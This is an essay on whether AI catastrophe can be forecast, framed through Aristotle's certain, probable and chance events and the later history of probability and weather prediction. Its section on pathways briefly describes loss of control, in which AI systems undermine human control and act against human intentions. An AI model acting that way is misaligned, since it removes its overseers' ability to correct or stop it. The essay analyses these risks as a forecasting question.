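# Aristotle's certain, probable and chance events as a test of whether AI catastrophe can be forecast

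## The question, the pathways and what a forecast is

Forecasting AI catastrophe means estimating how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to do harm on the scale of a great plague or worse, and by when. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, put probabilities on threats to humanity's existence. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates, although the participants had incentives to share their best arguments. One group may simply have been wrong, but such persistent disagreement also raises doubt about the estimates themselves. Can anyone forecast the ways in which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, or are some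 of them matters of chance?

An old form of this doubt comes from Aristotle, who in *Metaphysics* sorted events into those that happen always, those that happen for the most part and those that happen by chance, and held that there is no science of chance events. A dropped stone always falls, so its fall is a certain event, fixed by its causes. Summer heat is a probable event, because high summer is usually hot but can have a cold week. Finding treasure while digging a hole for a plant, which is Aristotle's own example, is a chance event, because planting does not generally lead to treasure. "Probable" here means happening for the most part, not having a numerical probability. Anyone can calculate the probability that a roulette ball lands on 17, but that outcome is not probable in Aristotle's sense, because the ball usually lands elsewhere.

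The question concerns systems that companies are building now. By late 2026 AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, can finish software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, are good enough at cyberattack that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends monitoring them continuously.

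### What counts as a catastrophe

Published thresholds for an AI catastrophe differ enormously. California's law on frontier AI (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths or a severe disruption of the social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses about 10% of the world's population, with eventual recovery still possible. That is some 800 million people, about sixteen million times the Californian figure. Two people who agree on everything else can therefore give very different probabilities of "AI catastrophe" because they define the term differently.

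A tenth of humanity is the threshold that best fits the fears about advanced AI, but it needs a clearer definition before anyone can forecast with it. Grey and Segerie count the people a disaster affects, and their examples range from the Black Death to mass unemployment. They also list the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. This was well under a tenth of the people then alive, so the influenza qualifies only if the sick are counted along with the dead. A forecasting question is easier to settle later if it counts deaths over a fixed period, for example more than 10% of humans dying within five years with AI as a main cause, though people may still disagree about the cause.

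An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers. Chin defines existential risk as the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, and treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk. Extinction is the obvious case, and Grey and Segerie add the permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced AI systems and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Either of these could begin with few deaths, so a forecaster who counts only deaths could miss it.

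Researchers have tried to make the idea measurable. Matthews (2024), writing in Vox, reports how a study of disagreement over AI risk defined an "unrecoverable collapse": the human population falls below one million, or the world's yearly output falls below one trillion dollars, and stays there for a million years or more. The definition is exact, but it can't be used to check a forecast, because nobody could confirm the collapse until the million years were up.

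### The pathways

A pathway is a chain of events by which advanced AI could lead to a catastrophe. Chin divides each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant skills, the event is the release of the weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The hazard can exist for years without the event, because the skills that help an attacker also help medical research.

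In the loss-of-control pathway, AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, it requires a system that can undermine human control, is inclined to use that ability harmfully, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity.

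In deliberate misuse, a person, a group or a state uses AI to design a pathogen or to attack the computers that run a power grid. The AI system may work exactly as its makers designed it. Grey and Segerie worry that one motivated attacker with AI help could do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money.

In an accident, nobody intends the harm, and no AI system has to be pursuing a goal of its own. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident" theory, according to which small failures in a complex, tightly coupled system can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to be working as intended.

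In a race between developers or between states, a company that fears losing its lead or a government that fears a rival's army has a reason to cut back on safeguards that cost money or take time. Bengio and colleagues name this pressure as one influence on where and how people deploy AI.

The slow pathway is a gradual loss of human influence. People and institutions hand over one decision after another to AI systems, because the systems decide well or because competitors have already done so, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and distinguish it from active loss of control, in which the systems work against oversight. Chin likewise lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

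These pathways overlap, and races overlap with all the others, because a race kills people only when it leads to a war, an accident, an escaped system or a stolen weapon. For that reason Grey and Segerie class both races and accidents as "risk amplifiers", which make other risks more likely and more severe. Anyone who adds up the separate probabilities of the pathways will count some catastrophes twice.

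### What a forecast is

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as "a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity before 2050". Much expert writing on AI risk, even careful writing, contains no forecasts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control, and shortly afterwards that early signs point to highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as "an imminent concern". Both statements may be true, but neither includes a probability or a date, so later events can't show how good they were.

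Terms that grade evidence can also be mistaken for estimates of probability, though an event can be very likely even when the studies of it are poor. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 empirical studies, checking whether each measured what it set out to measure and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible". They warn against reading this as "unlikely", because they use the label to grade the strength and direction of the evidence, which came from systems available up to mid-2025, and not to estimate probability.

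One outcome can't show that a stated probability was right, and it can show that the probability was wrong only if it was 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8 and the day stays dry. The forecast left a one in five chance of a dry day, so it could still have been right. If it had rained, the rain would have been consistent with 0.8, but also with 0.6 or 0.95.

A single outcome provides some evidence for one forecast over another. Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe before 2050 a probability of 0.05 and another gives it 0.5. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, the first person will have assigned 0.95 to what happened and the second 0.5, so the outcome favours the first by a ratio of 1.9 to 1. That is weak evidence, about as much as a single toss landing heads gives for a coin being two-headed rather than fair. A catastrophe would favour the second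 person by 10 to 1, though there might be no one left to make the comparison.

We can test probability forecasts by looking at many of them together. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events assigned a probability of 0.8 should occur. If only half do, the forecaster is overconfident, even though no single forecast can be shown to be wrong.

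The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, turns the comparison into a single number. If p is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the score for one forecast is (p − o)². A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it does not, which is sixteen times as much. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

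If the forecaster answers 0.8 on each of ten questions and eight of the events happen, the average squared error is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, which is 0.16. If only five happen, the average rises to 0.34, and the forecaster would have done better to answer 0.5 each time, which gives 0.25.

The squaring has a purpose. Suppose events of some type really happen with frequency q, and a forecaster says p each time. The average score over a long run is then

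q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true frequency. The expected score is then q(1 − q), and a forecaster can score below this only by distinguishing cases where the event is more likely from cases where it is less likely.

Forecasting skill includes telling cases apart, which calibration does not measure. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives a 0.5 chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but the forecasts don't help anyone plan around the rain. A second forecaster says 0.8 on half of the days and 0.2 on the others, and it rains on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better (lower) score of 0.16.

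All of this requires many questions, and rare events require even more. Suppose two forecasters answer 20 independent questions about events that each have a true probability of 1%. One says 1% every time, and the other says 5%, which is five times too high. If even one of the events happens, as it will in about 18% of such sets, the second forecaster gets the better score. AI catastrophe is a single question, so anyone who wants to judge a forecaster on it beforehand must use that forecaster's record on other questions.

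### Reference classes and base rates

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an event within a reference class, which is the set of past cases they compare with the new one. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular house burns down this year looks up how many similar houses burned in earlier years. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster for the prediction site Metaculus, points out that many terrible events are routine. Wars, famines and pandemics have recurred throughout history, so a forecaster can say with some confidence how often they happen.

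An event without precedent has no such record. De Neufville advises using the records of the most similar cases instead. A nuclear war would differ from a conventional war but would probably escalate in a similar way, and superintelligent AI may have something in common with earlier inventions. The comparison is less useful when the cases are less alike, but he prefers a poor comparison to none.

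Every case belongs to many classes, which makes it hard to choose a base rate. Advanced AI can be classed with new technologies, none of which killed a tenth of humanity within five years, or with encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, a number of which ended in extinction. The first class gives a lower base rate for catastrophe than the second, and counting more carefully within either will not settle which class to use.

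Forecasters can also follow a chain of events forward. In de Neufville's example, a pedestrian who sees a car coming can judge whether it will hit without knowing how often cars hit people. This works well over a few seconds, but over longer chains the possible outcomes multiply, and a missing link can ruin the result even for people who know the process well. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the bomb's designers assumed that only one isotope of lithium, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. Lithium-7 reacted too, and the yield was two and a half times what they had calculated.

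## Aristotle's three classes of events

Aristotle came to the three classes in *Physics* through a dispute about whether chance exists. Some earlier thinkers denied that it does, arguing that everything people attribute to chance has a cause. If a man goes to the market and meets someone he wanted to see but did not expect to find, for example, he is there because he wanted to shop. Aristotle agreed that such events have causes. But people who know this still say that some events happen by chance and others do not, and he wanted to find out what distinction they were making.

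Aristotle begins with how regularly events happen. Some happen always and others for the most part, and he says nobody calls chance the cause of either. The remaining events are those that everyone says happen by chance. He treats "always" and "by necessity" as going together, and he doesn't specify how often "for the most part" is.

An event's class depends partly on its circumstances. Aristotle says that frequent rain in winter is unremarkable, but that people attribute frequent rain in summer, or hot weather in winter, to chance. We therefore cannot classify rain without specifying when and where it falls.

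The weather examples come from an argument against Empedocles, who thought that most parts of animals had arisen by chance and that well-formed animals had survived while the rest died out, a little like natural selection. Aristotle replied that teeth nearly always grow in the same way, sharp at the front and broad at the back, and that nothing due to chance is so regular. This much follows from his definitions, but he then concluded that teeth must grow for a purpose, because he assumed that whatever is not a coincidence happens for an end. That assumption is doubtful, because regularity is evidence against chance but leaves the question of purpose open. On his opponents' account, rain is regular because vapour rises, cools and falls as water, but it does not fall in order to make the corn grow.

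### Chance as an accidental cause

Regularity helps to identify chance events but does not explain how they come about. To explain that, Aristotle distinguishes a cause in its own right from an accidental cause, which brings about a result only by coinciding with something else. A builder's skill is the cause of a house in its own right, since building houses is what the skill is for. If the builder also plays the flute, then a flute player built the house, but the flute player is only an accidental cause because the flute-playing contributed nothing. A builder has countless attributes, so a house has countless accidental causes, and Aristotle calls such causes indefinite.

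Aristotle's main example of a chance event is a man who recovers some money. In the version commentators usually tell, a creditor goes to the market to see a play and happens to meet his debtor, who pays him. The creditor would have gone there to collect the money if he had known the debtor was coming. If he had gone to look for the debtor, or if he regularly collected payments at the market, he would not have got his money by chance.

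The creditor was at the market because he wanted to see the play, and the debtor was there on some errand. Neither motive explains the repayment, because wanting to see a play does not generally lead to recovering a debt. It did this once because it coincided with the debtor's errand. Almost any other motive would have done as well. Aristotle suggests that the creditor might have been following or avoiding someone. In this sense, a chance event has indefinite causes. They are real, and anyone can name them after the event, but nobody could have worked out from the result which motive would produce it.

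Aristotle can therefore hold both that things happen by chance and that chance, strictly speaking, causes nothing. Every chance event results from a person acting for a purpose or from a natural process. He adds that some accidental causes are closer to the result than others. For example, fresh air or the sun's heat might account for a sick man's recovery, but a haircut could not. He does not develop the point, but it suggests that people can sometimes say what would make a chance event more likely.

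Aristotle counts a coincidence as chance only if it has a result that someone could have aimed at. *What's a chance event?* (2022) contrasts his view with that of John Stuart Mill, for whom chance is the meeting of independent chains of causes. Antoine Augustin Cournot developed a similar idea in the nineteenth century. The article illustrates Mill's view with the storm that wrecked much of the Spanish Armada in 1588, since the weather and the invasion had separate causes. The storm would also satisfy Aristotle's condition, because the English would gladly have sunk the fleet themselves. Two strangers happening to sit in the same row at a play would not satisfy it, unless the meeting mattered to one of them.

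### Luck and spontaneity

Aristotle distinguishes between two Greek words for chance. *Tyche*, or luck, belongs only to those who can deliberate and choose. A stone, an animal or a small child can't do anything by luck, although luck can affect them when an adult does something to them by chance. *Automaton*, which translators call "spontaneity", is the wider term and includes luck. If a horse wanders off and so escapes being killed, it moved spontaneously, because moving saved it but it didn't move in order to be safe. A tripod that falls and lands on its feet, ready to sit on, is another example, as is a stone that falls and hits a man as if someone had thrown it.

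An eclipse that happens while someone is washing is neither luck nor spontaneity. Aristotle remarks that it would be absurd for a man to complain that he had bathed in vain because the sun was not eclipsed, since people do not bathe to bring about eclipses. Dudley (2018), in *Aristotle's Views on Chance and Their Contemporary Relevance*, takes this to mean that chance events must relate to human aims. Every situation contains countless coincidences, and people ignore nearly all of them.

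Disasters can count as chance too. Aristotle calls luck bad when the result is bad, and uses "misfortune" only when the bad result is significant. He notes that people also call a man fortunate who narrowly escapes a great evil, because the mind ignores the small margin and treats the evil as though it had happened to him.

"Chance event" covers both luck and spontaneity. Whether a coincidence involves a person's plan or a falling stone makes little difference to forecasting.

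### Why there is no science of chance

In the sixth book of *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argues that there is no science of chance events because they cannot be taught. A doctor can teach that honey-water is, for the most part, good for patients with a fever. The doctor can teach an exception only if it also follows a rule. If honey-water failed at the new moon, for example, that failure would itself happen always or for the most part, so it would no longer be a chance event. The exceptions that are still due to chance follow no rule, so the doctor cannot teach them.

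The argument allows that people can be wrong about which events are accidental. If honey-water does fail at the new moon and no doctor has noticed, every doctor will wrongly call the failures accidental.

*Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle's work on scientific proof, gives a more formal version. A demonstration reasons from premises that hold necessarily or for the most part, and its conclusion holds in the same way. Chance events happen neither necessarily nor for the most part, so nobody can demonstrate them. Dudley also concludes that nobody can predict them, arguing that the aim of science is prediction, which is possible only where unusual events can be excluded. But prediction doesn't always need demonstration. A bookmaker can offer odds of four to one on a horse without proving anything about the race, and Aristotle's argument about proof doesn't show that those odds are wrong.

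An earlier book of *Metaphysics* gives the example of the gardener who finds treasure alongside that of a traveller who lands on the island of Aegina unintentionally, because a storm drove him off course or pirates captured him. The storm is a cause of his arrival, but he had no reason to go to Aegina, and a different storm or different pirates could have brought him to the same harbour.

### The thirsty man and the question of necessity

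In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle asks whether the causes of a chance event, if it has any, already settle that it will happen. His example is a man who will die by violence if he goes out. The man will go out if he gets thirsty, and he will get thirsty if he eats spicy food. Either he is eating it now or he isn't. If each step necessarily led to the next, what he is eating now would already settle whether he dies this way, and the same reasoning would make everything in the future necessary. Aristotle rejects that conclusion. He says that the chain runs back to a starting point and no further, and that nothing else causes this starting point to come to be.

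Aristotle accepts that the man must die at some time, since every living body already contains what will destroy it. But whether he will die of disease or by violence is not yet determined. An event can therefore be certain under a general description and a matter of chance under a more detailed one, and a forecaster may know that something will happen without knowing when or how.

Scholars disagree about how much Aristotle leaves undetermined. Dudley thinks that Aristotle used accidental events to reject determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. Jordan (2016), in *Ab alio movetur*, defends a determinist reading. *What's a chance event?* also treats Aristotelian chance as compatible with necessity, because the creditor and the debtor may each have had reasons that made it necessary for him to be at the market, even though neither went there to meet the other.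 The determinist reading fits the market story well but is harder to reconcile with the example of the thirsty man, in which Aristotle presents universal necessity as a conclusion to avoid. Richard Sorabji argued in *Necessity, Cause, and Blame* (1980) that a coincidence has no cause, since nothing explains why its parts come together. On any of these readings, someone who knows only the creditor's plans can't foresee the payment.

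Necessity can also be conditional. In Aristotle's example, a saw must be made of iron if it is to do its work. Dudley calls this hypothetical necessity and contrasts it with the absolute necessity of mathematics. It does not follow from a saw's need for iron that anyone will make a saw, and this matters for arguments that loss of control is certain.

### The possible, the probable and the sea battle

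*Prior Analytics*, Aristotle's treatise on the syllogism, distinguishes two senses of "possible". The first covers what happens for the most part but not necessarily, such as a man's hair turning grey. The second covers what could go either way, such as an animal's walking, or an earthquake's happening while it walks. Aristotle includes chance events in the second group because they have no natural tendency to go one way more than the other. He says science and proof deal with the first group.

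In *Rhetoric*, a handbook for public speakers, Aristotle defines the probable (*eikos*) as what usually happens, among things that could be otherwise. A speaker can argue that a son probably loves his father, because sons usually do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy*, no notion of probability before the modern period was numerical.

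The same handbook quotes a joke by the poet Agathon, that it is probable that many improbable things will happen to people. Aristotle warns that a dishonest speaker can drop the qualification and use this to argue that a particular improbable thing is probable. Over a long enough period, some unlikely disaster may well be likely, but that does not make any particular one likely.

Aristotle's most famous example of an open future is a sea battle. Suppose one man says that there will be a sea battle tomorrow and another says that there won't. If one of them is already speaking the truth, the matter seems settled and deliberating about it seems pointless. In *On Interpretation* 9, Aristotle infers that nothing would then happen by chance and everything would happen by necessity. He replies that it is necessary that the battle will either happen or not, but neither outcome is itself necessary.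 Commentators still argue over whether he meant that neither man's statement is true yet, or that one is true without being necessary. A forecaster can leave that unresolved, because someone who gives the battle a probability of 0.3 asserts neither that it will happen nor that it won't.

In this passage, Aristotle uses "fortuitous" for whatever may turn out in either of two opposite ways, and he doesn't mention rarity. In *Physics*, by contrast, his chance events are all surprises, such as the unexpected payment. An account of the three classes has to cover both kinds.

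### Frequency or kind of cause

Scholars have offered two accounts of how Aristotle distinguishes the classes. On the frequency reading, he sorts events by how often they happen. Dudley takes this view and gives winning a lottery as an example of an event that is always unusual. The text strongly supports this reading, because Aristotle explicitly says that what happens always or for the most part is not accidental and does not happen by chance.

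On the causal reading, the classes are defined by how a result is connected to its cause, and frequency is only a sign of that connection. An event happens for the most part when something's nature tends to produce it and will do so unless something else interferes. Mendelsohn calls this "interrupted necessity". The text supports this reading, since Aristotle says that natural things always tend towards the same end if there is no impediment.

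Acorns are a problem for the frequency reading. Most of them rot or get eaten, so on this reading oaks would be chance events, which no one thinks Aristotle believed. A defender of the frequency reading could count only the acorns that grow into trees, since all of those become oaks. But that choice already depends on knowing that acorns grow into oaks unless something, such as a squirrel, interferes. That knowledge is explicit in the causal reading, so it seems the better account of the probable class.

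#### An even coin toss

A fair coin lands heads half the time, which is neither always nor for the most part, so heads is a chance event on the frequency reading. *What's a chance event?* reports a proposal that commentators can at least agree that chance events must be "unusual or rare", but heads is not rare, so this requirement goes beyond Aristotle's wording. On the causal reading, heads is a chance event because the toss is a cause of the coin landing on one side or the other, and heads results from incidental details of the toss, such as its height and spin. If someone has bet on heads, the result is also luck in the strict sense.

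Both readings therefore put the coin in the class that has no science, though a modern forecaster would find few events easier to assign a probability. That way of thinking was not available to Aristotle. Norton (2022) argues that the ancients, who used dice and lots constantly, developed no theory of the chances of single outcomes because they did not need one for their purposes.

Classifying events by frequency alone also causes difficulty with dice. A six comes up once in six throws on average, so it is a chance event, but "not a six" comes up five times in six, so it happens for the most part. By this count, almost any rare event has an opposite that belongs to the probable class. The causal reading avoids this result because "not a six" is only a name for five accidental outcomes, and a die has no tendency towards it that a six interrupts.

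#### An eclipse

Aristotle says that some things happen always, some for the most part and some by chance. University of Vermont's *Physics Book II, Chapter 5 196b10-33*, a set of line-by-line teaching notes, points out that he never says every event falls into one of these classes. An event that happens occasionally but by necessity might belong to none of them. For example, a total eclipse of the sun returns to any given town only about once in several centuries, but it doesn't happen by chance, since the motions of the sun and moon determine when it occurs.

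Aristotle's remarks on eclipses suggest a better answer. In *Posterior Analytics* he says that demonstrations about the moon's eclipses always hold in so far as they concern that kind of event, although any particular eclipse comes and goes. An eclipse occurs whenever the earth blocks the sun's light from the moon. The frequency that matters is how often the result follows when its causes are present, which for eclipses is every time. If a frequency reader counts this way, an eclipse is a certain event on both readings, however rare it is.

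#### A regular coincidence

Suppose two neighbours leave home at eight every morning, one to buy bread and the other to pray, and meet at the corner. Neither goes out to meet the other, and their errands are unrelated. On the causal reading, each meeting is accidental, even though anyone who has watched the street for a week can predict tomorrow's. On the frequency reading, the meetings are not accidental, because they happen every day. Aristotle's words favour the frequency reading here.

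A causal reader may answer that lasting regularity is evidence of a hidden cause. Aristotle reasons this way in the *Eudemian Ethics* about people who seem to be always lucky. He argues that luck does not produce the same result again and again, so either these people succeed through something in their nature or luck is not what it seems. Similarly, the neighbours may meet because the whole town gets up at the same hour. But if their reasons really are separate, the causal reader has to accept that some chance events are easy to predict. Unpredictability must then be shown case by case, whereas the frequency reading comes close to making it part of the definition of chance.

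No single reading fits everything Aristotle wrote about chance. The most defensible interpretation is that an event's cause makes it accidental, and that an accidental event is a chance event only if it also does not happen regularly. This interpretation counts the coin toss and the creditor's meeting as chance events but excludes the eclipse and the neighbours.

### "Certain, probable, unknowable"

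A common modern summary, usually credited to Hald's *A History of Probability and Statistics and Their Applications before 1750* (2003), divides Aristotle's events into the certain, the probable and the unknowable. The book mainly covers seventeenth- and eighteenth-century mathematics, and Hald, a statistician, says in the preface that he is not a historian of science.

"Certain" is acceptable if it describes the event and not anyone's confidence. Eclipses were just as necessary before anyone could explain them. "Probable" matches Aristotle's usage in *Rhetoric*, as long as the reader does not attach a number to it.

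Aristotle denies that there is a science of chance meetings, a body of general truths from which someone could derive them. He also says that chance seems obscure to human beings, and thinks people have good grounds for saying so, because its causes are indefinite. But it is misleading to call such meetings unknowable. The creditor knows afterwards exactly why he went to the market and how he got his money, and a friend who had heard both men's plans that morning could have told him beforehand that he would meet his debtor.

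People who give this summary often add that Aristotle thought the outcomes of games of chance were unknowable. In *On the Heavens*, he mentions knucklebones, which the Greeks threw like dice. He says it is impossible to make the same winning throw ten thousand times, but fairly easy to make it once or twice.

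## How later science reduced the class of chance events

Later scientists made Aristotle's class of chance events smaller in two ways. They found the causes of some events that had seemed accidental, such as the appearance of comets, and could then predict each case. For others, such as dice throws and human deaths, they found only a stable rate and still could not predict a single case. A forecaster who knows an event's cause may be able to predict it even if it has never happened before, but one who relies on a frequency needs a record of many similar events.

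### Finding a cause

For most of history comets appeared without warning, and people took them for omens. In 1705 the English astronomer Edmond Halley published the orbits of 24 comets, which he had worked out using Newton's theory of gravity. The comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed almost the same path, so Halley concluded that they were a single comet and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues later calculated how far the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. They expected it to pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on 13 March.

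Pierre-Simon Laplace argued in *Essay on probabilities* that even the most trivial event follows from the laws of nature as necessarily as the revolutions of the sun. When people could not see how an event was connected to everything else, they attributed it to a purpose if it recurred regularly and to chance if it did not. People relied on both explanations less as knowledge grew, and Laplace held that they were only an "expression of our ignorance". He thought that a mind that knew every force and every position at one moment could calculate the whole future.

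Laplace was right about comets, but finding a cause often leaves something else unexplained. Sheynin (2012), in *History of Statistics*, gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who called chance an idol and denied that it existed. Kepler's own laws of planetary motion could not explain how elongated each orbit is, so he had to treat the elongation as random. Newton then proved that it depends on the planets' velocities, which left the velocities to be explained.

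### Finding a stable frequency

Medieval scholars adopted Aristotle's phrase "for the most part" and usually regarded frequent events as probable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But they had no way to calculate with this idea of probability. It was easier to start calculating with dice, because anyone can list all the ways they can fall.

Sometime between about 1613 and 1623, Galileo wrote a short note, *Concerning an Investigation on Dice*, about a puzzle with three dice. Six combinations of numbers add up to 9 and six add up to 10, yet gamblers knew that 10 came up more often. Galileo explained that some totals come up more often because more arrangements of the dice produce them. Three dice of different colours can land in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely ways. Three different numbers can fall in six orders, a pair and a single number in three, and three equal numbers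 in only one.

| Combinations making 10 | Ways | Combinations making 9 | Ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 6 | 6, 2, 1 | 6 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 6 | 5, 3, 1 | 6 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 6 | 4, 3, 2 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 3 | 5, 2, 2 | 3 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 3 | 4, 4, 1 | 3 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | Total | 25 |

The probability of a 10 is therefore 27/216, or 12.5%, and the probability of a 9 is 25/216, or about 11.6%. As Sheynin points out in *Theory of Probability* (2018), a gambler could ignore all the other totals and compare 27/52 with 25/52. Even then, the gap would be twice as large as the usual random variation only after about 2,700 throws of 9 or 10, or more than 11,000 throws altogether. The counting is also easy to get wrong. Leibniz thought that two dice were as likely to make 12 as 11, although 11 can fall in two ways (5 and 6, or 6 and 5) and 12 in only one.

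Galileo's method cannot predict the next throw. Sheynin remarks that probability theory studies regularities in large numbers of similar events and, like Aristotle's sciences, does not study the isolated accident. Still, a gambler who knows the frequencies can bet on the next throw more sensibly than one who doesn't.

Unlike the odds of a dice roll, the odds of death at a given age can't be worked out from symmetry, so they have to be estimated from records. John Graunt analysed London's death records in 1662, and in 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used records from the city of Breslau to estimate how many people survived to each age. His table has 445 people alive at 40 and 377 of them still alive at 47, so the odds that a man of 40 would live another seven years were 377 to 68, or about 5.5 to 1. A company selling annuities could use those odds to set a price without knowing when any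 of its customers would die.

### Bernoulli's theorem

In *The Art of Conjecturing*, published posthumously in 1713, the Swiss mathematician Jakob Bernoulli argued that whether an event is contingent depends mainly on what people know. He held that a die thrown with a given position and speed can land in only one way, and that the present state of the winds, vapours and clouds fixes tomorrow's weather just as firmly. People call eclipses necessary and the weather contingent because they have learned to calculate eclipses. An event can therefore be contingent for one person and necessary for another who knows its causes. Aristotle, by contrast, thought chance depended on how the event comes about, regardless of who observes it.

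Bernoulli's theorem concerns what people can learn when they do not know the causes. Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials and happens m times. For any margin ε, however small,

P(|m/n − p| ≤ ε) → 1 as n → ∞.

With enough trials, the observed frequency will almost certainly be as close to the true probability as anyone likes. Bernoulli's example is an urn with 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones, from which someone draws a pebble, notes its colour and puts it back. He calculated that 25,550 draws would make it at least a thousand times more likely than not that the share of white pebbles drawn would fall between 29/50 and 31/50. Better approximations have since reduced this number to about 6,500.

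Bernoulli's theorem assumes that the contents of the urn stay the same. Leibniz questioned this assumption in a letter to Bernoulli in 1703. New diseases keep appearing, he wrote, so no number of past deaths can fix the limits of future ones. He added that nature's habits hold only "for the most part", a phrase he wrote in Aristotle's Greek. Bernoulli answered that if the proportions change, people must make new observations. This works for an insurer, who can revise the table every few years, but it works poorly if the first new observation is the disaster itself.

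A numerical probability can express ignorance rather than an observed frequency. Sheynin describes an 1837 problem in which Siméon-Denis Poisson imagined an urn of white and black balls in an unknown proportion. If every possible mixture is equally likely, the probability of drawing white is 1/2, which Poisson said expressed the complete perplexity of our minds. Someone who had drawn from an urn thousands of times might also arrive at 1/2, but with much better grounds. Poisson and Cournot used "chance" for the objective probability and "probability" for the one that depends on what a person knows.

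### The meeting of independent causes

Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, disagreed with Laplace about what chance is. In 1843 he defined a chance event as the meeting of independent series of causes. Sheynin traces the idea from Aristotle's examples through Thomas Hobbes, who in 1646 described a traveller caught in a shower. The journey and the rain each had a cause, but neither caused the other. Cournot's own example was two brothers killed on the same day. Their deaths may well have a common cause if they were serving in the same unit, but the coincidence is probably due to chance if one died on the northern frontier and the other at the foot of the Alps.

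Cournot believed that a mind far superior to ours would still recognise chance, but would make fewer mistakes about which causal series were independent. This seems to match what people mean by a coincidence. Complete histories of the weather and of a traveller would together show that he got wet, but neither would contain a reason for him and the rain to meet.

It is less clear that Cournot found a limit to prediction. Laplace's imaginary mind could follow both series of causes and foresee their meeting, just as a friend who knew both men's plans could have foreseen the creditor's meeting with his debtor. Ordinary forecasters have to know which series will matter, which is difficult because any number of others might cross the one they are watching. Where such meetings are common, forecasters can instead count how often they happen. A traveller who goes out every day will get wet on a fairly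 steady share of days, even though each soaking is a coincidence.

### Small differences that grow

Henri Poincaré, the French mathematician, identified a more serious obstacle to forecasting. Sheynin reports that, for Poincaré, an event may be random because its causes are numerous and complicated, or because the system is unstable, so that a small cause has a considerable effect. A cone balanced on its tip will fall, but a slight tremor or a breath of air determines the direction. Even if we know the laws of motion perfectly, the forecast can fail because nobody can measure the starting position closely enough.

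Instability can also produce the stable frequencies that gamblers rely on. Poincaré considered a roulette wheel with many narrow red and black sectors of equal size. A tiny change in the push moves the pointer from red to black, so nobody can predict one spin. But for the same reason, almost any smooth spread of pushes gives red and black nearly half the spins each, so a forecaster can predict these frequencies without knowing exactly how the croupier's pushes vary. Not every unstable system has such stable frequencies. Sheynin notes that a coin has a fixed number of outcomes whose probabilities persist, whereas a chaotic motion becomes more unstable with time and can follow countless paths.

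In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was simulating weather on an early computer, using equations that contained no randomness. He restarted a run from the middle and typed in 0.506 where the machine had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away until the two no longer resembled each other.

### The weather

Aristotle gave frequent summer rain as an example of what people attribute to chance. Forecasters can now often predict it several days ahead, and meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace that figure, usually credited to Lorenz, to Jule Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

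If errors doubled every five days regardless of their size, halving the initial error would always add five days to a forecast, and there would be no final limit. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at small scales grow faster, so each improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before. If the first halving adds five days, the second two and a half, and so on, the total gain never reaches ten days, however good the instruments become. *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, by Selz and Craig, describes how this happens in physics-based simulations. Tiny disturbances grow quickly where warm, moist air is rising, then spread to larger scales, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns. Kerry Emanuel, quoted by Penn State, also puts the limit at around two weeks, and research he worked on suggests that new technology could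 add four or five days to current forecasts.

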